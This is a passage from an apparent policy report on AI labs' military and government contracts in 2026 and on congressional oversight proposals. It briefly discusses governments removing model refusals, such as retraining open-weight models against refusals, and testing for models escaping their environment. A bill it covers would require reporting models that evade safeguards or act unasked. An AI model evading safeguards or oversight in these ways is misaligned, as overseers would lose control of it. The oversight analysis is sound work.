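Google may already have changed Gemini's own refusals as well as its filters. In February, Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, told colleagues about reporting that Google had "removed some model-level restrictions" for the department's unclassified work. He reproduced the message in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). The phrase suggests a change to the model itself, but Turner was repeating press reports, and a journalist might have used "model-level" loosely.

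Under either interpretation, Google has less control over its safeguards than OpenAI claims to have over its safety stack. Google's reported terms require it to help change the safeguards if the government asks. OpenAI's published terms do not specify what happens if a filter blocks a lawful request.

Legal experts told Nolan that Google's contract appeared to be the most permissive yet. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called it "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. Bullock agreed that OpenAI seemed to have a contractual guarantee against some surveillance that Google lacked, but cautioned that the unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine it. This caution matters because OpenAI chose which passages to publish, while Google's terms were leaked.

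### Google's defense and its employees' objections

Google defended the agreement without discussing its terms. Spokesperson Jenn Crider said the company was proud to be one of many suppliers supporting national security, and that it remained committed to a "private and public sector consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Her statement nearly repeats the contract's wording, so it does not answer the objection that the wording isn't binding.

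Google can also argue that refusing would have achieved little. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, and the department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused them. This is a fair defense of Google's own decision, but each company that accepts the standard makes it harder for the next one to refuse. After the May announcement, officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its reservations, according to a New York Times report quoted by Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

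More than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter urging chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work. The letter reached him on the day Google made the deal. Their main argument was that harmful uses on classified networks "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them", according to Gadget Review's *Hundreds Of Google Employees Revolt Over Pentagon AI Deal*.

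Anthropic's experience supports this, since the company could not see what the military did with Claude once the model was on a classified network. The employees called a complete refusal "the only way" to be sure of avoiding association with such harms. If they meant that no safeguard could reduce the risk, they went too far. A lab could reduce it by insisting on access to logs, control over its classifiers and a role for employees with security clearances. OpenAI says it got at least the last two. The reported terms of Google's amendment include none of the three.

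Turner had tried to get Google to propose something similar. He sent his 25-page proposal, with contract language and oversight mechanisms, to Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Hassabis passed it to policy staff, but by Turner's account nothing came of it before Google signed. Turner then resigned. He is a committed opponent of the deal, and Google has not published its own account.

The protest was much smaller than the one over Project Maven in 2018, when about 4,000 employees signed a petition. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues did not know about the new agreement because Google had never clearly announced it internally. On the day Google signed, Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote in a staff newsletter that the company supported an emerging consensus on the "lawful use of AI", but he did not mention a deal.

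### The drone-swarm contest

Two months earlier, Google had turned down a more explicit weapons project, the department's $100 million contest for technology to control swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Its entry was among the successful submissions, but the company withdrew on February 11, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). It officially cited a lack of resources. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records that Bloomberg reviewed.

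BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* quotes a spokesperson as saying that Google wanted to focus on "initiatives where our models are most effective". That may be true, but Google probably also had ethical reasons, since it got through the first round and then withdrew after an ethics review.

Google can evidently still decline to build a particular military product, even though it removed its pledge on weapons in 2025. It has much less say over how the military uses a general model. The contest was for software that converts spoken commands into digital instructions for drones, a task a language model might do reasonably well. If officers tried to use Gemini for this on a classified network, the reported terms would not let Google veto a lawful operation.

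Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic also submitted a proposal during its dispute over autonomous weapons. Entering the contest did not necessarily mean accepting weapons without human control. A person who commands a swarm by voice has some control over it, although the drones might still choose their own targets.

### xAI's agreement for Grok

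xAI's agreement is the least documented of the three labs' deals. A defense official confirmed in February that the company had signed and that the military could use Grok in classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard and did not respond to Axios' questions.

Neither xAI nor the department has announced any limit on surveillance or weapons. The contract might contain such limits, but xAI has not claimed that it does, whereas OpenAI and Google both responded to criticism by pointing to limits of some kind. It is also unclear whether xAI runs any classifiers, whether its employees can see how the military uses Grok, and whether it trained a version that refuses less. In July, Warren asked the department how xAI's February terms differed from those it announced in May.

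When xAI signed, Claude was the only model available on the classified systems, and defense officials admitted that replacing it would be very difficult. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by September 10 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He expected the rest to move by the end of September, a few weeks after the department's original 180-day deadline.

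Michael also told reporters that people using Maven, Palantir's military software, liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok "way faster than both of them". Michael had led the negotiations that ended in the break with Anthropic, so he had an incentive to praise its replacements. His remarks are still useful evidence that the military was using Grok on Maven by September, under terms that outsiders cannot check.

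### The announcement of May 1, 2026

On May 1, the Department of War announced in a press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, that SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle would put their AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7 for "lawful operational use". The department did not say whether this phrase means the same as "any lawful use".

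Michael described the eight companies as a mix of "open source" suppliers, labs with proprietary models, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

| Company | What it mainly supplies | Public evidence about its terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Proprietary models | Published excerpts and a heavily redacted contract |
| Google | Proprietary models, cloud | Press reports of the main terms |
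| SpaceX (xAI) | Proprietary models | An official's confirmation, with no text |
| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services | Cloud infrastructure | Nolan reports terms similar to OpenAI's and xAI's |
| Nvidia | Chips, open-weight models | Nolan reports terms similar to OpenAI's and xAI's |
| Oracle | Cloud infrastructure | The announcement only |
| Reflection | Open-weight models, planned | The announcement only |

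The department disclosed almost nothing about how it had customized the models or what limits it had accepted. It did not name the models, publish any contract language, describe any safeguards or say who would monitor use. It also gave no prices or starting dates. Breaking Defense noted that it was unclear whether the department was paying the companies anything.

The release says the department "has entered into agreements" with all eight companies, but a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some were still finalizing the details. The department may therefore have announced some of these deals before settling terms on surveillance or weapons. In July, Warren asked the department whether all eight companies had accepted identical language.

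Michael presented the agreements mainly as a way to avoid depending on one supplier. He said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", an obvious reference to Anthropic. This reasoning is sound even for someone who supports Anthropic's red lines, since any single model can fail or fall behind its rivals. But having several suppliers also makes each lab's objections matter less, because if one model refuses a task, the department can send it to another.

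### Open-weight models on classified networks

Michael did not name the open-source suppliers, but he probably meant Nvidia and Reflection. Nvidia, best known for its chips, also releases open-weight models. Reflection, a startup that Nvidia backs, plans to do the same. It had not publicly released any model when Warren wrote her letter in July, so the department had chosen a supplier whose product outsiders could not evaluate.

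An open-weight model would give the department more freedom than any of the contracts with OpenAI, Google or xAI seems to. The department could run the model and remove its safeguards without the developer's involvement, although EdgeRunner's results suggest that removing them would require training specifically against refusals. It could also fine-tune the model on secret reports without showing them to anyone outside the government. No supplier could withhold the model or shut it off, the danger the department had claimed to see in Anthropic.

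A ban on mass surveillance in such a contract would therefore depend entirely on the department's compliance. Testing would also matter more, because only the department could examine the modified model.

It is unclear from the announcement whether the department will use open-weight models this way. Nvidia or a cloud company might run the models for it and keep some control, or Nvidia might mainly contribute chips and software. The department promised only that the companies would "provide resources to deploy their capabilities".

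### The models on GenAI.mil

Most of the department's staff use AI on an unclassified network, through a platform called GenAI.mil. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Gemini. On August 31, 2026, the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, which SpaceX supplies under the name Starshield AI. All three are approved for Impact Level 5, so staff can use them with sensitive unclassified information. By August 31, 1.7 million of the department's more than 3 million personnel had used the platform, according to MeriTalk.

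Some of that use reflects pressure from leadership, so the number of users is weak evidence that the tools help. When the platform opened, Hegseth told staff that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day", according to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

The best-documented difference from the public versions is that the department runs the models in an environment separate from the commercial products. A former defense official told Nextgov (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026) that the Defense Information Systems Agency builds this environment while the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers might break in or the model might get out. OpenAI has promised that data on the platform will stay in the government's environment and that the company will not train its public or commercial models on that data.

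This kind of security work takes time. OpenAI and the department began preparing ChatGPT Mil in February and expected to launch it in early July, but it arrived almost two months late. It launched with GPT-5.4 Terra, although OpenAI already had a newer version, 5.6, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. In January, Hegseth had set a target of giving users the latest models within 30 days of public release.

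ChatGPT Mil lets staff build reusable versions of the chatbot for tasks such as filling out travel forms, and its "Offline Search" function provides citations. Grok for Government offers fast and expert modes and "playbooks" that save a team's methods. These are mostly conveniences, and commercial products have comparable features.

It is harder to tell whether the military versions refuse less. OpenAI announced its model's safeguards would support "all lawful uses", which suggests they should not block legal requests, but neither OpenAI nor the department has published a refusal rate. For Gemini, the only evidence is the reporting about model-level restrictions that Turner repeated.

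Officials from OpenAI and the department told Nextgov that they did not want anyone to use the GenAI.mil models for combat. OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is poorly suited to combat because it needs a network connection and a lot of computing power. Neither statement is a contractual ban. The ban on classified information probably does more to keep the models out of combat, since detailed attack plans are normally secret. But the platform can still support operations indirectly. OpenAI suggests, for example, using it to draft transportation requirements for the combatant commands, which run the military's operations.

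Users have mixed opinions. One official preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for working with text, and was glad to have the choice. Another required staff to run every product through AI at least once before presenting it, partly to force them to learn.

A third official, who pays for Claude at home, told Vincent that 20 minutes with it accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil could not connect to an email inbox or other programs, and said, "I can't build agents." Yet the department had claimed in May that its personnel had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents" on the platform. These accounts could both be accurate if the department counts any saved chatbot with its own instructions as an agent, while the official meant a program that can work in other software without a person copying over its answers.

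## Agreements with governments outside the United States

Other governments buy AI from many of the same companies as the Defense Department, some on looser terms. Britain has published its memoranda with three labs in full, and a leak exposed Israel's cloud contract with Google and Amazon. France keeps its military contract with Mistral AI secret, but Mistral publishes its standard terms for customers that run its models themselves.

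| Arrangement | What may be customized | Who monitors use | Which safeguards stay | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral and the French armed forces | The model's training, on defense data | Probably the ministry's own AI agency | Unknown | Unknown |
| Britain's memoranda | A version of Gemini for English schools | Not covered | Not specified | Nothing, because they are not binding |
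| OpenAI's country partnerships | Language, tone, curriculum, compliance with local law | Not stated | OpenAI's general red lines | Not stated |
| Israel's contract with Google and Amazon | Unknown | No known role for the companies | The companies' usage policies, at least on paper | The companies reportedly may not suspend service |
| Microsoft and Israel's defense ministry | Unknown | Microsoft, without reading content | Microsoft's standard terms | Microsoft disabled some services in 2025 |

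### Mistral and the French armed forces

AMIAD, the French defense ministry's AI agency, signed a first agreement with Mistral in March 2025. It covered developing products for French defense and research on subjects such as robotics and embedded models, which run inside a device, according to Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche* (2025). A three-year contract that followed in December gives the armed services and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models, assistants and document tools, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*. The ministry did not disclose the price.

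Mistral said in January 2026 that its products would run on France's own infrastructure and that it would fine-tune models on defense data, Marchandon reported for Reuters. France's Ministère des Armées may also be able to retrain the models itself. In one job notice, it asks for experience in fine-tuning language models, and in another it seeks an engineer to build large models from its own data, including radar images and underwater sound. The notices suggest that the ministry would not need Mistral's help to train a model to stop refusing a request, whereas only Anthropic can retrain Claude Gov. They don't prove that French officials alter Mistral's models, and the contract might forbid it.

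Mistral's usage policy bans content related to "weapons development, military and warfare", almost the same words that OpenAI deleted in January 2024, but it does not apply to products that run on a customer's or partner's infrastructure, or to Mistral's open-source models. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, recorded the ban in May 2026 and still listed the exclusion in July.

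A French officer who planned an exercise with Mistral's public chatbot would therefore break the policy, but could do the same work with the same model in a ministry data center. Anthropic grants exceptions to particular government customers, while Mistral's exclusion from its policy depends only on whose computers run the model, so it would also cover a private arms manufacturer with its own servers.

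The French contract could contain separate limits on use, but neither side has published any, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, doesn't seem to want them. "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," he said in May 2026, according to AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026). He argued that a defense ministry has far more legitimacy to make these decisions than a supplier, and promised customers "total sovereignty over weapons operation". Mistral also has contracts with the armed forces of Singapore and Luxembourg, and defense provides 10% to 15% of its revenue.

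Mensch accepted that Mistral is responsible for choosing its customers, but its one real decision comes before the sale. If a customer's government or conduct changed later, Mistral could decline to renew the contract, but the customer might already have a working copy of the model. RTÉ's *Mistral defends military AI, expands data centres* (2026) reported that Mensch has also defended military AI on the grounds that Europe's adversaries are using it. This is a reasonable argument for supplying the French army, but it doesn't justify doing so without conditions.

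In March, Mistral AI (2026) published standard terms for customers that run its models themselves. Under these terms, the company may audit a customer once a year, with ten business days' notice and access to the customer's premises and computers. If it finds unauthorized use, it can charge extra fees or require the customer to destroy unauthorized copies. Customers whose licenses set limits, such as a maximum number of users, must also report their totals every quarter.

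It is unclear whether these terms apply to the French armed forces, which could easily have negotiated their own. The audit right is stronger on paper than any right Anthropic is known to have for Claude Gov, but in practice it would mostly protect Mistral's revenue. A count of users does not show what they did, and an auditor has no military ban to enforce if the usage policy doesn't apply. The ministry also seems unlikely to give a commercial auditor unrestricted access to a classified site.

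As an exception, the standard terms require customers that use Mistral's audio products to follow the usage policy even on their own infrastructure. If the French army accepted these terms and used a Mistral voice to read out orders, it would apparently be bound by the ban on military content. Mistral probably didn't intend this, because the rest of the clause is about voice cloning and fraud.

Army Recognition expects the French army to use Mistral mainly for staff work, such as translating manuals and summarizing intelligence notes, but describes this as an inference. In *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »*, Thierry (2026) mentions uses that go further: drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and running Pendragon, a robotic military unit. AFP noted that Mistral's smaller models could be built into drones and other weapons. OpenAI, by contrast, describes its agreement with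 the Defense Department as cloud-only, which keeps its models off such devices. The French arrangement seems looser on this point, but the contract is secret, so outsiders can't confirm whether France has agreed to keep Mistral's models out of weapons.

France's arms procurement agency is also reviewing its contract clauses to force suppliers to use open architectures, which let the military plug in AI from start-ups or from the ministry's own agency, according to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026). This should make any one supplier easier to replace, which the US Defense Department also wanted after its break with Anthropic.

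French civilian officials have been more open than the armed forces. The Ministère de l'économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025) sets out how two parts of the government would run a trial of Mistral's Medium model across ministries. This agreement is between officials and is not Mistral's contract, but AMIAD could presumably publish something similar about who is responsible for testing and oversight without revealing military secrets.

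### Britain's memoranda

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. Under their own terms, all three are voluntary and not legally binding, so a company that broke its promises would face reputational damage at most.

Google's agreement with the UK goes furthest on customization. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company agreed to try to develop a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum that meets the government's expectations for safety in education. Here the government asked for a more restricted model than the public gets, whereas the US Defense Department has mostly asked for fewer restrictions. Google also agreed to explore a "Gemini for Government" offer, but the memorandum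 does not describe how that product would differ from the ordinary one.

Only OpenAI's memorandum mentions defense as a possible area of work. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides may develop "sovereign solutions" in areas including justice, education technology, and "defence and security". They did not define "sovereign". It could mean anything from keeping data in Britain to letting British officials run and modify the model, and OpenAI's control over safeguards would differ greatly between the two.

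The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), covers public services, science and security research but has no terms on customization. It did lead to a product, an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. Anthropic later announced that DSIT had chosen it to help build and pilot the assistant, starting with help for people looking for work. According to DSIT, British officials also use OpenAI's GPT-4o in a tool that sorts the public's responses to consultations.

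None of the three memoranda provides for anyone to monitor how the government uses a model, though they do help the government examine the companies' products. Google promised Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, priority access to its frontier models and more information about what they can do. That should help British officials judge a model before they buy it.

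Britain's Ministry of Defence would need a separate, binding contract to use any of these models, and that contract would set the limits on military use. Google's memorandum creates no financial commitments and does not oblige either side to pursue a commercial deal. The memoranda therefore differ in kind from the Defense Department's prototype agreements, which commit money and require specific work. More of their content is public mainly because they contain much less that anyone would want to hide. Australia took the same approach in April 2026, publishing a memorandum with Anthropic that records the two sides' "shared understanding and intent" (Australian Government, 2026).

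### OpenAI's country partnerships

OpenAI has published more definite rules on what foreign governments may change through its OpenAI for Countries program. The program offers to help governments adopt AI, and OpenAI aimed for ten projects in the first phase. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) explains how far the company will adapt its models to a country. Its first example is a pilot of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods.

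A local version of ChatGPT may use a different language or tone, but OpenAI says localization "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If a country's law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, each affected answer must state what type of information is missing and why. The same applies to anything added.

Suppose a country bans publishing opinion polls in the week before an election, and a student there asks ChatGPT which party is ahead. Under OpenAI's rules, the local version could omit the poll results, but it would have to tell the student that it had removed them because of the election law. It could not claim that there were no polls or that the governing party was winning.

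These promises cover only products that OpenAI provides to consumers. A ministry that built its own chatbot on an OpenAI model would write the standing instructions and could tell the model to avoid a subject. OpenAI does not promise in its post that the chatbot's users would be told about the omission.

OpenAI's broader red lines apply to every deployment, including those for governments. The company promises to keep its models from contributing to serious harms, including "acts of violence", terrorism, persecution, mass surveillance and weapons of mass destruction. Three weeks after publishing the post that lists these harms, OpenAI agreed to let the Defense Department use its models for all lawful purposes, which include lawful military violence. OpenAI presumably meant to rule out only unlawful violence, but the post doesn't make that distinction. The post also rules out mass surveillance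 in general, while the rule OpenAI announced for the Defense Department covers only domestic surveillance. Read literally, OpenAI's red lines would bar Estonia from using its models for mass surveillance of a foreign population, but its published terms with the Defense Department would not bar the United States from doing so.

This compares a public statement of principles with excerpts from a signed contract, so the difference might only show that OpenAI writes more generous terms when it is not negotiating. A foreign defense ministry might well get terms closer to the American ones. OpenAI's post also does not explain who would check a localized model, or what OpenAI would do if a government demanded a change that its rules forbid. OpenAI can at least refuse such a change as long as it runs the service itself.

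### What Israel's cloud contract stops Google and Amazon from doing

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion contract, known as Project Nimbus, to provide the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI, according to Misbar (2025). The customers include the defense ministry and the Israeli Security Agency. Google told The Intercept (2024) that the ministries using its commercial cloud under Nimbus "agree to comply with our Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy".

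The Guardian later obtained leaked documents from Israel's finance ministry, including the final version of the contract. The newspaper reported that the companies cannot suspend Israel's access or restrict how the government uses their services, even if Israel violates their terms. The contract has not been published, so outsiders cannot check its exact wording or look for exceptions.

Google's statement and the leaked terms could both be true, because the ministries may have promised to follow Google's policy while Google gave up its main means of enforcing it. American agencies buying on ordinary federal terms can also generally keep a service during a dispute, but their supplier can bring a formal claim. It is unclear what remedy, if any, Google and Amazon kept under Nimbus.

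The contract also predates ChatGPT, and it is unclear how it would apply to a language model that refuses requests. If an Israeli officer asked Gemini to choose targets and it declined, Israel could argue that Google was restricting its use of the service. Google could reply that it had supplied the same model to Israel as to everyone else. Under a different law, the D.C. Circuit accepted an argument much like Israel's when it treated Claude's trained refusals as a form of control over the product.

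Israeli officials worried that a foreign court might order Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data and forbid them to tell Israel. Another clause therefore requires the companies to signal any such handover by sending Israel a coded payment, according to a version of the investigation republished by The Wire. The payment is a four-digit sum in shekels, made up of the foreign country's telephone code followed by zeros. A payment of 1,000 shekels would mean that the United States, whose code is +1, had obtained data.

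This clause covers data and does not affect what Israel may do with AI. It gives Israel a secret way to learn about the companies' disclosures, while the companies have no known way to find out how Israel uses their technology. None of the agreements with the Defense Department is known to contain a similar clause, but so much of their text is redacted that we can conclude little from the comparison.

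Outside pressure does not seem to have produced more information in 2026. EFF's *Google and Amazon* (2026) reported in April that Amazon had ignored the group's letters about Nimbus since late 2024, and that Google had repeatedly promised a response but never gave a meaningful one.

### How Microsoft came to cut off an Israeli military unit

Microsoft kept the power that Google and Amazon reportedly gave up, and used it in September 2025. eWeek's *Was Microsoft Tech Used to Harm People in Gaza?* reports that the company supplied Israel's defense ministry with cloud services and AI under its own acceptable use policy and AI code of conduct.

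Microsoft's first review, published in May 2025, followed accusations that the Israeli military was using its products for surveillance and operations in Gaza. The company and an outside firm found no evidence that Microsoft's technology had harmed people there. The finding was weak reassurance because, as Fortune reported, Microsoft conceded that it "does not have visibility" into what customers do with its software on their own servers. It also could not know how they used its products through other companies' clouds.

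On August 6, The Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Nine days later Microsoft (2025) announced a second review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it. The company said its standard terms prohibit storing phone calls obtained through broad or mass surveillance of civilians.

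The most direct evidence was the customer's content, which the reviewers did not look at, according to Capacity (2025). Al Jazeera's *Why has Microsoft cut Israel off from some of its services?* reported that they relied instead on Microsoft's own records, including communications and financial statements. An invoice might show that a military unit was renting an enormous amount of storage and paying for transcription software, but not whose calls were in the files or whether a court had approved the recording of each one.

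In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit within Israel's Ministry of Defense. The review had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's account. Smith credited the newspaper with helping the review, because its sources "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments" (quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud*).

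Unlike Anthropic with Claude Gov, Microsoft ran the servers that held the recordings, but it had promised customers not to look at their data. Most customers would be alarmed if Microsoft dropped that promise, but it means a lab can't enforce a ban on surveillance just by controlling the servers. The contract also has to let somebody examine how the customer uses the servers, even if only after a credible complaint.

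Microsoft disabled only specified subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, and did not end its relationship with the ministry. The cutoff came 50 days after The Guardian's article, which gave the unit plenty of time to copy its files elsewhere. The Israeli military also has large contracts with other technology companies. EFF nevertheless called the decision a positive step and contrasted it with the silence from Google and Amazon. Microsoft employees had been protesting against the company's work with Israel for months, and Microsoft had fired five of them. The protests may have made the company more willing to act, though Smith attributed the decision to the review.

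Microsoft's case is the clearest public example of a large technology company enforcing its usage rules against a military customer. Microsoft would have found it harder to cut off an American agency buying on ordinary federal terms. It also had less to fear from Israel than Anthropic had from the Defense Department, which could damage Anthropic's business with every American defense contractor. A company willing to cut off a foreign military may therefore be much more cautious with its own government.

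## What Congress, auditors and safety laws can check

Microsoft cut off the Israeli unit only after journalists discovered what it was storing. In the United States, several bodies could find out how the government uses AI without waiting for a leak, though most examine the model or the lab, and few can see what an agency does with a model after delivery. Congress writes the Defense Department's budget and many of its rules, the department has its own testers and lawyers, and some labs have started giving outside evaluators more access.

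### Senator Warren's letters

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on March 23 and July 6, 2026, about his department's use of AI. In the second letter, she complained that the department had given no details of its contracts except that they allowed "lawful operational use" on classified systems.

In her July letter, Warren asked ten questions and set a deadline of July 20. She requested the full text of the agreements with all eight companies announced in May, including changes proposed during the negotiations. She asked whether OpenAI's terms on May 1 were the same as on February 28, which would help show whether the March wording on purchased data ever took effect. She also asked whether the contracts allow incidental surveillance, how the department checks AI-generated targeting information, how it decides what level of human judgment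 is "appropriate", and whether any of the eight companies got narrower terms that the department had not offered Anthropic.

It is unclear whether the department answered the July letter. It had no legal duty to, because a senator's letter cannot compel a reply. Congressional committees can subpoena documents and read classified ones in private, but in July Republicans chaired the committees and Warren was in the minority.

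### What the last defense act requires

Congress has more power through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defense policy. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal 2026. One requires the Defense Department to develop a standard way to assess the models it uses, including their performance, security and compliance with ethical principles. Congress did not set a minimum standard that models must meet.

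The department has until June 2027 to finish the framework and until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. This is very slow compared with Hegseth's target of giving users new models within 30 days of release. By 2028 the department will probably have replaced its 2026 models several times.

A system counts as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. GenAI.mil, with 1.7 million users, qualifies, but a model that forty analysts use to rank targets might not. Basumallik and colleagues worry that the most powerful systems, used for the most serious decisions, may have very few users.

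The act also gives Congress more information about autonomous weapons. Under Directive 3000.09, senior officials normally approve such a weapon before development and again before it enters service, but the deputy secretary can waive these reviews for an urgent military need. The department must now notify the defense committees of a waiver within 30 days. The notice must be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary, and must give the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. An earlier act requires annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. But a chatbot that recommends targets to an officer is not an autonomous weapon, so Congress would not normally learn how the military uses one through either requirement.

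A third provision required the department to set up a committee of senior officials by April 1, 2026, to plan for advanced AI, including the guardrails it will need. At the end of June, there was no public sign that the department had done so. The law does not require an announcement, so the committee may have been meeting without one. Its report to Congress is due on January 31, 2027.

### The bills of 2026

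The break between Anthropic and the department led senators to propose a series of bills on military AI. The Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), a summary of the first, argues that some command decisions are too consequential for machines to make. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares it with later proposals, including these:

| Bill and sponsors | What it would add | Exception or gap |
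|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | Bans on AI for nuclear launch, for monitoring people in the United States and for lethal force without appropriate human judgment | The secretary could waive the last ban in "extraordinary circumstances" |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | Documentation and audits of high-consequence uses | The department could delay telling Congress about some of them |
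| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act (Kelly) | Records of targeting decisions | Mainly about autonomous weapons |
| HALO Act (Schiff) | A designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements | Mainly about autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
| RAIDA Act (Coons and Reed) | Testing throughout a system's life | Exempts some systems that the secretary considers safer, unless Congress objects |

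Schiff's bill has the best testing rules. It would require the department to test weapons in realistic conditions with civilians present, whatever type of contract it used to buy them. That would close a possible gap for prototype agreements like the labs'. The bill would also protect whistleblowers, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout*.

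Americans for Responsible Innovation, a technology policy group, wants a "five-second rule" that would give a person at least a few seconds to consider an AI weapon's decision, Axios reported. The rule might stop the most mechanical approvals, but it would not have slowed the strikes on Iran much, because Central Command averaged one target every 86 seconds. That pace would have met the rule even if a single officer had approved every target.

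In October, Senators Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced a bill that would require large AI contractors to tell the Defense Department about their security practices, who can access their model weights, and cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without being asked, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). Contractors would have 72 hours to report the theft of a model's weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behavior once they knew it was material. Every 90 days, they would have to certify that their information was still accurate.

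The bill covers companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, but a deal's value may be hard to determine. It would cover all four labs with July 2025 agreements if the $200 million ceilings count, but perhaps none if only committed money counts.

Labs would be reporting to the department on their own models and staff, so these reports would help it judge its suppliers but wouldn't help anyone judge the department itself. A weaker proposal, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would have the department offer AI contractors only voluntary guidance on insider threats.

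### The defense bill before Congress in December 2026

The defense bill for fiscal 2027 is the most likely way for any of these ideas to become law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on June 10. That version mostly followed the bill by Coons and Reed, and Republicans accepted the text, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

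The Senate version would require that people be able to supervise and stop a covered system. The department would have to record the data and logic behind each system's choice of targets, and keep a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. This kind of evidence was missing after the strike on the school in Minab. The rules would apply to military AI used in targeting as well as to autonomous weapons, so they might cover a language model inside Maven.

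The Senate version also bans the three uses in Slotkin's bill, and Just Security considers its ban stronger than the bill's because it has no waiver. But Basumallik and colleagues note that it does not directly address the waivers in Directive 3000.09, so the department might argue that those still apply. The Arms Control Association found the text less specific on domestic surveillance than rival Democratic bills. This lack of detail matters for purchased data, where most of the dispute is about what counts as surveillance.

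The House version has fewer firm limits. It would give the department a year to update Directive 3000.09 and extend it to AI that recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about using force. It would also create a program for reporting AI incidents. An early draft allowed protected disclosures by service members, civilian staff and contractors at any level, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

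Such a program could give the OpenAI engineers working inside the military a safe way to report a problem. But it might not cover a breach of contract. If an officer asks a model to track Americans and it does so accurately, the model has not malfunctioned, so an official might not consider this an AI incident.

Neither version seems to require the department to publish its agreements with the labs. Just Security also found that none of the Senate bills systematically requires an assessment of how a particular AI system might harm civilians.

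The bills then ran into a dispute over the war with Iran. On July 14 the Senate voted 50 to 46 to start debate, short of the 60 votes needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Democrats blocked the bill because they objected to the war, although its AI rules came largely from their own party. The House passed its version 216 to 212 on July 22, with most Democrats opposed for the same reason (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026).

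Negotiators from the two chambers usually write a compromise text and can drop provisions from either version. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg, that the final package could appear within days. It was unclear which military AI rules it would contain. In July, Just Security had described it as "highly likely" that at least some would become law.

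### The department's testers, lawyers and inspector general

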